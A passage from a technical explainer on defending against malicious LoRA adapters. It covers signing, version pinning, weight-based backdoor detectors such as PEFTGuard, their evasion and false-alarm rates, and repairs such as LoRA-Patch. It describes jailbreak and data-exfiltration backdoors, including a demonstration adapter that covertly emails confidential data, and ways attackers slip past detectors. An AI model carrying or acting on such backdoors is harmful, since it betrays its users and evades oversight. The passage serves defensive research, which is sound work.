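3. The user obtains the matching public key and computes Verify(public key, m, s). This succeeds only if someone used the matching private key to sign exactly that list.
4. The user confirms that the public key really belongs to the publisher. One way is a certificate, in which a third party vouches that a key belongs to a certain company or email address.
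5. The user hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list. The user should also reject files that aren't on the list, since one extra file was enough to exploit the naming flaw in diffusers.
6. The user reads the provenance record, a statement of how the publisher made the adapter. It should identify the base model, the training data, the software and the person or service that ran the training. The publisher can include this record in the signed list.

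The identity step is easy to neglect. Anyone can create a key pair and sign a file, including the owner of the Open-OSS account, so users learn very little from a valid signature unless they know whose signature to expect.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a model-signing specification in which one signature covers a list of hashes for all of a model's files. The signature is stored in a separate file, so publishers don't have to change the model's format. Publishers can sign with their own keys, with certificates from an authority, or through Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an existing login and records it in a public log. The log helps publishers notice if someone else signs in their name.

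Signing every file is especially important for adapters. If an author signs only the weights, an attacker can edit the chat template or the configuration file without invalidating the signature. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, recommends that signatures also cover model metadata, so that users can detect changes to the chat template after release.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign commits, which are individual updates to a repository, and marks those with valid signatures as verified. This makes it harder to impersonate an author within a repository. But the site performs the check and stores the public keys, so the user still has to trust the host. The usual download commands don't require a signed commit. An organisation that wants a stronger guarantee has to obtain the publisher's key independently and verify the files itself.

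### Pinning a version

A user can also pin an adapter, which means always requesting one exact version instead of the newest. Every version on Hugging Face has its own commit identifier, which the user can specify to pin it. Names such as "main" or "latest" don't work, because the publisher can later attach them to different files.

Pinning would have helped with two of the problems in the 2026 cases. A user who had pinned a Mir2k model before 26 November would have kept the old template, although the dormant malware would still have been in the file. In the diffusers timing flaw, pinning would have made both requests fetch the same version, so the publisher could not have changed the files between them.

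Adapter users need to pin the versions of both the adapter and the base model. The adapter's configuration file has a field for the base model's version, but the publisher can leave it blank, and the software then normally fetches the newest version. The user may therefore end up running a combination of weights they haven't tested.

A user who requests a particular version still relies on the site to send the right file. The user can remove that dependence by storing the expected hash elsewhere and checking each download against it. Red Hat, which sells software for running AI systems, recommends in *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) that organisations identify adapters by their hashes and keep approved copies in a private store. Otherwise, a server that downloads an adapter every time it starts could begin using a changed file without anyone deciding to update it.

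The server needs a similar restriction. Red Hat describes a setting in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, that lets anyone who can send requests to the server load a new adapter while it is running. The setting is off by default and meant only for development, but operators sometimes copy it into live systems. Even careful checks at download would then not protect against an adapter that arrived by another route.

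A user who pins a version and never updates will also miss genuine corrections. A sensible procedure is to inspect and test each new version before replacing the old one.

### What a signature cannot show

A signature shows who published a file and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the weights are harmless. The table applies this distinction to the 2026 cases and to the two kinds of malicious adapter that are hard to catch with behavioural tests.

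| Problem | Pinning a version | Requiring the expected publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter | No help, because the first version was malicious | Exposes the fake, if OpenAI has signed the real one |
| Diffusers naming flaw | No help if the pinned version contains the file | No help if the publisher is the attacker |
| Diffusers timing flaw | Prevents a change between the two requests | No help if the publisher is the attacker |
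| Template changed after upload | Keeps the earlier template | No help, because the same publisher made the change |
| Tampered copy of an honest adapter | No help if the user pins the copy | Exposes a copy that claims to be the original |
| Backdoor by the adapter's own author | No help | Identifies the publisher but doesn't reveal the backdoor |

Someone who presents a tampered copy as an improved version can validly sign it under their own name, so the user must still decide whether to trust that person. An honest author may unknowingly sign an adapter with a backdoor that came from its training data or base model.

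Provenance records can help with these cases, but only if they are true. If researchers discover that a base model is poisoned, accurate records would let anyone find the adapters trained on it. But a dishonest producer could name a clean dataset and sign the false statement. The signature would make the lie easier to trace, which is some deterrent to a company with a reputation to lose but not to an anonymous account.

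A user could test the record by repeating the training, but random choices and hardware differences usually make the new adapter slightly different, so a mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty. The record would be more reliable if the company that ran the training wrote and signed it automatically, so that the producer couldn't edit it. The user would then have to trust that company, and the record still wouldn't show whether someone had poisoned the data beforehand.

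### Has anyone found a backdoored adapter in the wild?

None of the incidents described here is a confirmed case of an attacker publishing an adapter with a backdoor in its weights. The nearest example is Red Hat's reproduction of a laboratory demonstration. The adapter, a 35-megabyte file for a small Qwen model, made the model use an email tool to send confidential drug data to an outside address while giving the user a normal reply. This happened with both test prompts that contained such data and with neither of the two ordinary prompts. The email tool was a harmless substitute that only wrote to a local file. This small test, with an adapter made for the purpose, shows only that the attack is possible.

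The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that at least one such adapter is on a public site, and that researchers would have had a 10% chance of confirming it by now if it were there. Hearing of no confirmed case should lower their estimate from 50% to about 47%. The result depends mostly on the chance of detection, and there are good reasons to think that chance is low.

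The large scans mainly check for what ordinary security software can recognise, such as executable programs and suspicious instructions. Düzgün's scan examined chat templates and data outside the weights, but not how the models behaved. An adapter with a backdoor in its weights and nothing unusual in its other files would pass these scans.

Even conventional malware can go unnoticed for a long time. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that got past the site's scanner and apparently stayed online for more than eight months. They may have been researchers' experiments, but they contained code that investigators could find, which connected to a fixed internet address as soon as the model was loaded. A backdoored adapter could be harder to detect, because its only visible effect might be to recommend the wrong product when a certain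 topic came up.

Confirming a suspicion would also be difficult, because an investigator would have to find the trigger, show that the adapter caused the behaviour, and rule out an ordinary training mistake.

There is also reason to think that such adapters really are uncommon. The attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter and the Mir2k models wanted things like passwords and cryptocurrency, which ordinary malware can steal without altering the weights. Backdoored adapters make more sense for attackers with a narrower aim, such as getting harmful text past a particular safety filter. Those attackers would have little reason to want thousands of downloads, so researchers would also be less likely to notice their adapters.

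## Detectors trained on a pool of labelled adapters

A repository can't test every adapter for backdoors with every possible trigger, but it could train a classifier on adapters already known to be either clean or backdoored. The classifier would then label new adapters from their weights alone. The labelled adapters form a trusted adapter pool that serves as a reference set, and the classifier learns what a backdoor looks like only from this pool.

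### One tensor per adapter

The best-known detector of this kind is PEFTGuard, which Sun and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. A neural network normally needs inputs of one fixed size, but adapters of different ranks have A and B matrices of different sizes. PEFTGuard deals with this in three steps:

1. In each layer, it multiplies out BA for two of the four attention matrices, the query and the value. The product is as large as the frozen matrix it corrects, whatever the rank.
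2. It stacks the products from all the layers into a single block of numbers, called a tensor. For a model with L layers and matrices of d rows and k columns, the tensor measures 2L × d × k.
3. A small neural network takes the tensor as input and outputs "clean" or "backdoored". Its first layer is convolutional, which means that it slides small filters across the tensor and condenses it. The remaining layers make the decision.

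For Llama 2 7B, the tensor measures 64 × 4096 × 4096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. A rank-256 adapter stores the same information in 134 million numbers. The tensor is eight times larger because its shape must be uniform across adapters.

Accuracy depends heavily on how the network condenses the tensor. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with one that averages neighbouring entries, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 50%, no better than guessing. A layer that keeps only the largest entry in each area reached 89.3%. The useful signal therefore seems to lie in fine detail that averaging destroys, but nobody has identified it.

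### The 13,300 adapters in PADBench

Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on PADBench, their own benchmark of 13,300 adapters. Its groups add up to 5,900 clean adapters and 7,400 backdoored ones. A typical group has 250 of each, all for the same base model and the same task, such as classifying film reviews or news stories, answering questions or following general instructions. To make the backdoored adapters, they poisoned 5% of the training examples. The triggers include rare words, fixed sentences, a particular sentence structure and a Biblical style of writing.

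The classifier was trained on four fifths of each group and tested on the rest, so most tests used 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters. About 70% of the benchmark is for Llama 2 7B, and most of the adapters have rank 256, far above the ranks of 8 to 32 in Lelle's experiments.

PADBench labels an adapter "backdoored" if it was trained on poisoned data, whether or not the backdoor works. In one group, made with AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that redistributes the rank among matrices during training, the average attack success rate (ASR) was only 11.2%. Sun and colleagues deliberately kept weak adapters like these because an adapter that only occasionally produces toxic text can still do harm. A classifier trained on the AdaLoRA group nevertheless separated the two labels perfectly. It may have been detecting traces of poisoned data whether or not a backdoor resulted, as Lelle's weight statistic may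 have done. A user would probably want to know about either poisoned training data or a working backdoor, but they call for different responses.

### Accuracy on attacks that are in the pool

Sun and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each test. Average accuracy ranged from 98.3% to 100% across eleven combinations of task and trigger on Llama 2 7B, and fell in the same range on six other language models. On two models that handle images, it was above 99%. A classifier trained on only 100 labelled adapters reached 97%, and one trained on 200 reached 100%.

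The PEFTGuard paper also compares its detector with four older ones on a sentiment test and an instruction test. The sentiment test used adapters for RoBERTa with a fixed sentence as the trigger, and the instruction test used adapters for Llama 2 7B. Only one of the older detectors could handle the instruction test, because the others need a model that picks from a short list of labels.

| Detector | What it examines | Accuracy, sentiment | Accuracy, instructions |
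|---|---|---|---|
| T-Miner | Text that a second model generates in search of a trigger | 50% | – |
| AttenTD | The model's attention to a list of candidate triggers | 50% | – |
| PICCOLO | Words that the model is unusually sensitive to | 76% | – |
| MNTD | The model's internal response to a set of queries | 88% | 51% |
| PEFTGuard | The adapter's weights | 99% | 100% |

The gap is large, but the comparison puts T-Miner and AttenTD at a disadvantage. Sun and colleagues note that T-Miner was designed for an older type of network, and that AttenTD looks for single words, whereas the trigger here was a sentence. MNTD is the fairest comparison because it also learns from labelled examples, and it came within 11 points on sentiment.

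In all of these tests, the test adapters had the same kind of backdoor as the training adapters, and often the same trigger sentence. The near-perfect scores therefore show that PEFTGuard can recognise another copy of a backdoor already in its pool.

### Attacks that are missing from the pool

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on one kind of trigger and tested it on the others to see how it handled unfamiliar backdoors. All the adapters were for Llama 2 7B and classified news stories.

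| Trigger in the training pool | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on rare word | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98.3% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Rare word | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Sentence structure | 61.3% | 56.7% | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Biblical style | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% |

Only one of the twelve tests on an unfamiliar trigger went well. An accuracy of exactly 50% over three runs suggests that the classifier gave every adapter the same label.

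The classifiers still usually scored backdoored adapters higher than clean ones when the triggers were unfamiliar, with AUCs from 0.66 to 0.99, but their cut-off was in the wrong place. Someone with labelled examples of the new attack could move the cut-off, but a defender facing a new attack doesn't have those examples.

Training on a more varied pool greatly improved detection of unfamiliar triggers. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on three of four kinds of trigger and tested them on the fourth. They used contrastive learning, which pushes the clean and backdoored groups further apart, and averaged the weights of three classifiers trained on the same data. Accuracy on the unfamiliar trigger was between 90% and 95%, but it fell when any part of this method was removed. When sentence structure was the unfamiliar trigger, accuracy was 91% with the full method, 74% without contrastive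 learning, and 68% with one classifier instead of three. With only two kinds of trigger in the pool, accuracy was 59% at best.

These are good results for a hard problem, but the fourth trigger closely resembled the others. The news task, the attacker's chosen label and the poisoning method were also the same in every case, and real attackers can vary all of these. PEFTGuard caught none of the first four tampered public adapters in Chen and colleagues' tests, and it also classified as benign some adapters that become harmful only when combined.

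### New ranks, new methods and new base models

PEFTGuard was much more robust to changes in rank than Lelle's threshold, which was useless at any rank except the one it came from. A PEFTGuard classifier trained on rank-256 adapters was at least 98.7% accurate on ranks from 8 to 1024, and 96% accurate on rank 2048. This robustness may be partly due to multiplying out BA.

A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters also worked on three LoRA variants, with an accuracy of 99% or more. It failed on AdaLoRA, where accuracy was 50% and the AUC was 0.000. Every clean adapter scored higher than every backdoored one, so someone who inspected the highest-scoring adapters first would have checked all the clean ones before reaching a backdoored one. Sun and colleagues suspect that AdaLoRA's shifting ranks leave a different pattern in the weights.

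No one has published a test of a trained PEFTGuard classifier on a new base model. The high scores on seven language models come from seven classifiers, each trained on adapters for one model. Sun and colleagues say any change in input size requires a new classifier. They also say performance stayed strong when they shrank the tensors from several models to a common size, but they give no figures and leave transfer to unknown models for later work. Their claim that PEFTGuard transfers without further training refers to new attacks, ranks and PEFT methods.

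New base models appear every few months, and each would need its own pool of at least 100 adapters. A company or a repository can afford that, but most individual users cannot and would have to rely on somebody else's pool.

### An attacker who has the same pool

PADBench is public, so other researchers can use it to check PEFTGuard, and an attacker can use it to train a copy of the detector. Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard against such an attacker, who adjusts an adapter's weights until the copy no longer flags it.

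Random noise never got an adapter past the detector, even when it cut the adapter's clean accuracy from 97% to 65%. Calculated changes could, but Sun and colleagues conclude that they damage the adapter enough to be a serious drawback for the attacker. That is true of the crudest changes, which left clean accuracy at 45% and ASR at 14%.

The PEFTGuard results also include a case that is harder to dismiss. Every adapter passed the detector, clean accuracy was still 96.9%, and the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 45.5% with a standard deviation of 48.1 points. If that spread is between adapters, as it appears to be, most of them must have had an ASR close to either 0% or 100%. Somewhat under half would then have kept a working backdoor, and an attacker needs only one. PEFTGuard is robust against attackers who don't know about it, but much less robust against one who has studied it.

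### Twenty numbers instead of a billion

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) shows that a far simpler detector can do equally well on its own benchmark. The detector computes five statistics for the correction to each of the four attention matrices in one layer (the query, key, value and output projections).

Most of the statistics depend on the correction's singular values. A rank-16 correction can stretch an input along at most 16 independent directions, and the singular values σ1, …, σ16, ordered from largest to smallest, are the amounts of stretch along each direction.

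- The largest singular value, σ1, is the strength of the strongest direction.
- The Frobenius norm, or overall size, equals the square root of σ1² + σ2² + … + σ16².
- The energy concentration is E = σ1 / (σ1 + σ2 + … + σ16), the strongest direction's share of the total.
- The entropy is H = −Σ πj ln πj, where πj is the share of direction j. It is highest when all the directions are equally strong and falls towards zero as one takes over.
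- The kurtosis describes the individual entries of the correction. It is the average fourth power of their distance from the mean, divided by the square of their variance, and it is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

If one correction has singular values of 5, 5, 5 and 5 and another has 9, 3, 3 and 1, both have a Frobenius norm of 10, so a detector that measured only overall size could not tell them apart. But their energy concentrations are 0.25 and 0.56, and their entropies are 1.39 and 1.12. Kurtosis is 1 for a hundred entries split evenly between 1 and −1, and 50 for 98 zeros with a single 1 and a single −1.

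These statistics are based on the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule connecting a trigger to an output, so it may show up as one dominant direction, while an ordinary skill should be spread over more directions.

Four matrices with five statistics each give 20 numbers. The detector rescales each number by its mean and standard deviation in the pool, and then uses logistic regression, which multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

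score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w1z1 + w2z2 + … + w20z20 + b))

Here z1 to z20 are the rescaled numbers, w1 to w20 are the weights and b is a constant. The detector flags an adapter if its score is above a threshold.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a pool of adapters and trained a detector for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each pool had 100 poisoned adapters and 400 clean ones, 50 from each of eight public datasets. The poisoned adapters used two triggers, a rare word and a short phrase, and 1%, 3% or 5% of their training data was poisoned. Each detector correctly classified all 100 new adapters for its model, 50 clean and 50 poisoned.

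The table gives the AUC for each statistic on its own, averaged over the four matrices.

| Statistic | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.639 | 0.651 | 0.619 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.570 |
| Energy concentration | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Entropy | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.823 |
| Kurtosis | 0.831 | 0.979 | 0.786 |

The two measures of size are the weakest statistics on every model, which is consistent with the failure of Lelle's norm-based statistic on a larger Qwen. The best statistic differs from model to model. Poisoned adapters can also score higher than clean ones on one model and lower on another, so the table counts a statistic as useful in either case. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues find no pattern shared by poisoned adapters across all base models. In a comparison of 2,104 adapters, the base model affected the statistics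 more than poisoning did. A detector has to learn how to interpret the 20 numbers separately for each model, even though their format is the same.

In another test on Llama, they translated the strongest direction of the output matrix into words from the model's vocabulary. With 5% poisoning, a word from the attacker's intended output ranked about fifth on average. With 1%, it was usually missing from the top 20, as it was for clean adapters. An inspector could therefore sometimes read what a strong backdoor does from the weights, but usually couldn't detect a weak one this way.

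The 100% result calls for caution for several reasons. The poisoned test adapters had the same two triggers as those in the pool, and the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets. The benchmark description lists the tasks of the clean adapters but only the triggers and poisoning rates of the poisoned ones. If the poisoned adapters covered a narrower range of tasks, the detector could have learned to recognise the tasks rather than the poisoning. The experimenters also appear to have trained each adapter at a single layer, the one the detector reads, whereas public adapters usually change many layers. Finally, they assume an attacker who doesn't try to evade this detector, and they call robustness against one who does an open problem.

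### What the user still has to trust

A user of either detector doesn't have to trust the adapter, its publisher or its training data, which is an advantage over most of the checks available to users. But the user does have to trust three things about the pool.

These detectors need correctly labelled training adapters. In both studies the experimenters trained every adapter themselves, so they had good grounds for the labels, although a clean label is correct only if the public dataset contained no poisoned data. They would have no such grounds for labelling strangers' adapters. If they collected 400 popular adapters and labelled them clean, they would be assuming what the detector is supposed to determine.

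The base model also has to be trustworthy, since checks on an adapter's weights can't reveal a backdoor in the base. The user has to run the same base model that the pool's adapters were trained on. If the adapter's configuration file names the wrong base, the detector may compare the adapter with the wrong pool. Aharon and colleagues checked 80 public adapters and found that most didn't exactly match the expected base, which suggests that this could happen often.

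Finally, the pool has to resemble the adapters that the detector will check. Most attention has gone to new attacks, but the clean adapters in the pool matter just as much. In these studies, they were trained on a few public datasets with one team's settings. Public adapters come from thousands of people with different data, software and habits, so a detector could flag an unusual but clean one. Neither study reports a false-alarm rate on adapters published by third parties.

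### What a few wrong labels could do

A handful of random mistakes among 400 clean adapters would probably shift the learned weights only a little. The threshold can be more sensitive. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set aside a fifth of each pool, 100 adapters, to choose it. If all the poisoned adapters in this set score higher than all the clean ones, the threshold is

τ = c + (p − c)/4

where c is the highest clean score and p is the lowest poisoned score.

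Suppose the highest clean score is 0.10 and the two lowest poisoned scores are 0.60 and 0.90. The threshold is 0.10 + 0.50/4 = 0.225. If someone wrongly labels the adapter that scored 0.60 as clean, the highest "clean" score becomes 0.60 and the lowest poisoned score becomes 0.90, so the threshold rises to 0.60 + 0.30/4 = 0.675. One wrong label in 100 has tripled the threshold, and the detector will now pass any new backdoored adapter that scores between 0.225 and 0.675.

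A wrong label at a different score might have almost no effect. If the mislabelled adapter had scored 0.95, it would have overlapped with the poisoned group, and the method would have switched to a rule that one error hardly affects. That rule picks the threshold with the biggest difference between the share of poisoned adapters caught and the share of clean ones flagged.

Deliberate mislabelling is a greater worry. The detector is a classifier trained on examples, so someone who could add files to its pool could try to poison it as Lelle poisoned the prompt-injection filter. If the pool contained enough adapters with one kind of backdoor labelled "clean", the detector might learn to pass that kind and still catch the others. Lelle needed about 23 bad examples in a dataset roughly the same size as these pools, but there is no reason to expect the same number here.

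Testing can also fail to reveal the effect of wrong labels. If the detector flags a backdoored adapter that is labelled as clean in the test set, the tester will count a false alarm and may raise the threshold to get rid of it.

Neither study trained its detector with wrong labels, so the number of labelling errors either detector can tolerate is unmeasured. The experiment would be easy for anyone who has the pools, since it only requires changing some labels and retraining the classifier.

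### Screening 100,000 adapters

Benchmarks with equal numbers of clean and backdoored adapters make detectors look more useful than they would be on a public site, where nearly everything is presumably clean. Suppose a repository screens 100,000 adapters, 10 of which are malicious, with a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean adapters. It will flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 clean ones. Even if it also catches all 10 malicious ones, the share of alarms that are correct is

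10 / (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

An analyst who spent an hour on each alarm would need about six months of full-time work to find the 10.

The table repeats the calculation for other false-alarm rates, still assuming that the detector catches everything. The last column shows roughly how many clean adapters a tester would have to screen with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that row's rate.

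| False-alarm rate | Clean adapters flagged | Share of alarms that are correct | Clean adapters needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6,000 | 0.2% | 50 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50% | 30,000 |

Each published test used about 50 clean adapters. A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, and at that rate it would flag 6,000 clean adapters in the repository. To show that half of its alarms would be correct, a detector would have to be tested on about five times as many clean adapters as PADBench contains.

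The rate of ten in 100,000 is invented, and the true rate could be lower. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) also describes the scan that found five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories. That scan looked for tampering outside the weights, so it can't show how common backdoored adapters are. But if they were as rare as the models it found, a batch of 100,000 adapters would probably contain none, and every alarm would be false.

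False alarms matter less to a single user than to a repository. A user who gets a false alarm about a coding adapter can download a different one and lose very little. A repository that removed or publicly marked the work of 1,000 honest people would do real damage, and users would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

Screening can still be a useful first step. In the example, it cuts the number of adapters that need attention from 100,000 to about 1,010. If a second check also had a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first's, only about 10 clean adapters would fail both, and up to half of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two classifiers trained on the same pool probably wouldn't make independent errors, because an unusual but clean adapter is likely to trigger false alarms in both.

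In November 2026, *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, from the security company CrowdStrike, announced a "two-stage approach" to detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. This is the vendor's own claim, so buyers should ask for the method's false-alarm rate on adapters that CrowdStrike didn't make.

A second check could do without a pool. Microsoft's researchers argue in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that a useful detector must make no assumptions about the trigger or the backdoor's behaviour. Detectors trained on a pool can't meet that standard, since their examples of backdoors all have particular triggers and behaviours. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes Microsoft's alternative. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner first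 gets the model to reproduce text from its training. It then picks out suspicious phrases and tests whether each acts like a trigger, for instance by making the output unusually predictable.

The scanner needs no labelled examples or extra training, but it has to run the model, so it is better suited to checking 1,000 flagged adapters than 100,000 unscreened ones. Microsoft says it works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. An adapter that praised a brand in different words each time would be harder to detect.

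## Repairing an adapter with a trusted base model or trusted partners

When a detector flags an adapter, the user can throw it away or try to repair it. Repair makes sense if the adapter has a skill that is hard to replace. A user could also repair every stranger's adapter as a precaution. Either way, the user needs something clean to pull the adapter towards, such as the base model, a small dataset or a group of other adapters.

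### Measuring how an adapter changes refusals

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model as the clean reference. It targets jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. The method relies on the refusal direction, an idea from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024).

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, the hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. To find the refusal direction at a given layer, the user runs the model on some harmful requests and some harmless ones, then subtracts one average from the other:

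r = (average hidden state for harmful requests) − (average hidden state for harmless requests)

The result is a vector pointing from requests the model should answer towards requests it should refuse. The user computes it for the base model alone and again with the adapter attached. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

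On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a clean adapter turned the arrow moderately, and five backdoored adapters turned it much further. The test requests contained no trigger, so a user can make this comparison without knowing the trigger. However, one clean adapter is a weak baseline. The backdoored adapters had also trained on examples of compliance with harmful requests, which could weaken refusals in general, so some of the difference may be safety drift.

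### Probing and realignment

LoRA-Patch has two steps:

1. **Probing.** The user measures both refusal directions in the last eight of the model's 32 layers and rescales each arrow to length 1. Call the base model's arrow b and the adapted model's arrow c.
2. **Realignment.** The user finds the part of c that is at right angles to b, which is c − (c · b)b, and rescales it to length 1 to get o. While the model runs, the software changes each hidden state h in those layers to h + 1.1b + 0.6o.

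In two dimensions, suppose b is (1, 0) and c is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. The part of c at right angles to b is (0, 0.8), so o is (0, 1), and the patch adds (1.1, 0.6) to every hidden state.

The patch steers the adapted model mostly along the base model's refusal direction, with a smaller adjustment for how the adapted model represents refusals. It changes neither the base weights nor the adapter's weights, so the backdoor remains if someone runs the adapter without the patch. Preparing the patch took about 15 seconds on Llama 3 8B.

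The software adds the same vector to every input, with or without a trigger. The patch therefore seems to work by making the model more likely to refuse in general, although Huo and colleagues call this realignment.

### Results on five backdoored adapters

The adapters in the main test solved school mathematics problems. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Trigger | ASR, no patch | ASR, patch | Maths accuracy, no patch | Maths accuracy, patch |
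|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed word | 68.7% | 34.3% | 73.3% | 71.3% |
| A topic | 77.8% | 54.5% | 68.3% | 70.3% |
| A natural-looking phrase | 78.8% | 50.5% | 70.7% | 69.3% |
| Several triggers together | 74.7% | 31.3% | 70.0% | 66.3% |
| Any one of several triggers | 68.7% | 30.3% | 70.7% | 68.7% |
| Average | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% | 69.2% |

The patch nearly halved the average attack success rate (ASR) and reduced accuracy only slightly. As alternatives, Huo and colleagues tried further training on clean maths problems, pruning, and CROW, a method that trains for smoother changes between layers, but all three left the average ASR above 71%. Even so, an adapter whose trigger still works 40% of the time is not safe to use. Some of that 40% might occur with a clean adapter too, but there is no score for a clean adapter on the same requests.

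The results were weaker elsewhere. On Mistral 7B, the average ASR fell from 78.2% to 50.1%. With adapters for common-sense questions, it fell from 75.4% to 60.4% on Llama 3.1 and only from 78.6% to 71.1% on Mistral.

The results also depend on the settings. With the fixed-word backdoor on Llama 3 8B, the standard settings gave an ASR of 22.2% and a maths accuracy of 72.3%. Stronger steering cut the ASR to 10.1% but lowered accuracy to 66.3%. Steering the middle layers instead of the last eight eliminated the backdoor, but the model solved none of the maths problems. As with RoRA, a user who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the settings have worked.

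The probing step uses maths problems as its harmless requests by default, but general instructions would probably work better. When Huo and colleagues made this change, the average attack success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 39.0% to 22.8%, with no loss of accuracy.

Maths and common-sense questions are a weak test of whether a model is still useful after a patch that encourages refusals, because even an overcautious model is unlikely to refuse them. A better test would include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program.

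The patch was much less effective against an attacker who knew about it and trained the adapters accordingly. It cut the average ASR of those adapters from 79.2% to 62.2%.

### If the base is poisoned, or the backdoor has nothing to do with refusal

Huo and colleagues assume that the base model is clean. If a tampered base has lost its ability to refuse, its refusal direction is unreliable and the patch may do nothing useful. A base with a hidden jailbreak trigger refuses normally when the trigger is absent, so its refusal direction would look normal too. Pushing along that direction might even weaken the base's own backdoor, but no experiment has shown this.

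The method also has no obvious way to stop a backdoor that makes a model recommend a brand, write insecure code or mislabel an input, because such a backdoor could leave the refusal direction unchanged. If the attacker wants the model to refuse ordinary requests, a patch that encourages refusals might make the problem worse.

Li and colleagues tested BEEAR, another repair that strengthens refusals, against a backdoor that causes over-refusal. It did little on two Llama models, but on a Qwen model it lowered the ASR by 39 percentage points on one set of requests. A repair is therefore less likely to work when it doesn't match the backdoor's purpose, but it can still help.

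The survey also tested BEAT, a detector that attaches a harmful request to the user's input and looks for unusual changes in the answer. BEAT caught every triggered input in its original paper, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but at most 2% in the survey when the backdoor changed a classifier's label. It did no better against a jailbreak backdoor on the survey's small models, so the backdoor's purpose can't fully explain the low detection rate. Several of those models were poor at refusing to begin with.

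### Repairs against attacks from other stages

The detector test is part of a larger set of experiments in which Li and colleagues ran published attacks and defences on the same models, which had 1 to 4 billion parameters. They grouped the methods by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning, then tested five pairings of an attack from one stage with defences from another.

Two of the pairings tested repairs on adapters with a jailbreak backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Antidote deletes the weights that seem most responsible for harmful answers. Safe LoRA compares the base model before and after safety training, treats the difference as the safe direction, and adjusts the adapter layers that stray furthest from it. Its users therefore have to trust both versions of the base model.

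The table gives the ASR before and after each repair. "Instruct" marks models trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

| Model | Antidote, before | Antidote, after | Safe LoRA, before | Safe LoRA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 98% | 74% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 84% | 44% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3 4B | 70% | 70% | 62% | 36% |
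| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 4% | 6% | 8% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 50 requests, so a change of a few points means little. Safe LoRA was the safer choice because it helped modestly on most models and did little harm on any. Antidote helped on one model but did serious damage on another, Llama 3.2 3B, where it raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered without the trigger from 4% to 88%.

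The third pairing tested Safe LoRA against the backdoor from *LoRATK*, which an attacker merges into other people's adapters. The ASR fell by about four points at most. The Llama results show little, because that model refused almost none of the harmful requests even before the attack. On Qwen, the ASR stayed at 90.9% with one trigger scheme and fell from 89.9% to 86.9% with the other. Li and colleagues suggest that safety training mainly changes a model's attention layers, which would make Safe LoRA poorly suited to countering a backdoor in the feed-forward layers.

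The fourth pairing was the unsuccessful test of BEAT on a jailbreak backdoor. In the fifth, three defences hardened models before fine-tuning, and an attacker then planted a backdoor in the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers. Nine combinations of model and defence were tested with three triggers each, and the ASR was 100% in 24 of the 27 cases and 98% in the other three.

Ordinary safety retraining was just as unpredictable. Li and colleagues trained backdoored models on 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. The ASR fell from 56% to 6% on Qwen3 4B Instruct but rose from 82% to 88% on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct.

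They conclude that defences built for one stage rarely work against attacks from another. Five pairings on small models can't establish a general rule, and some of the failures may come from the models' weak refusals. But the tests give users good reason not to assume a repair will work outside the conditions in its original paper.

A natural response is to combine defences from several stages. Li and colleagues say there is preliminary evidence that two such defences, Vaccine and Lisa, complement each other. But the experiment they cite tested Lisa without Vaccine, so the benefit of combining them is still unconfirmed.

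### Mixing in clean weights and retraining

In the PEFTGuard paper, Sun and colleagues tried a different kind of repair called fine-mixing. The user mixes the backdoored weights with the clean weights from before fine-tuning, then trains the result on clean examples of the task.

For an adapter, the mixing step has a simple form if the mix is a weighted average. Let Δ be the adapter's full correction and λ the share of the backdoored weights that the user keeps. Then

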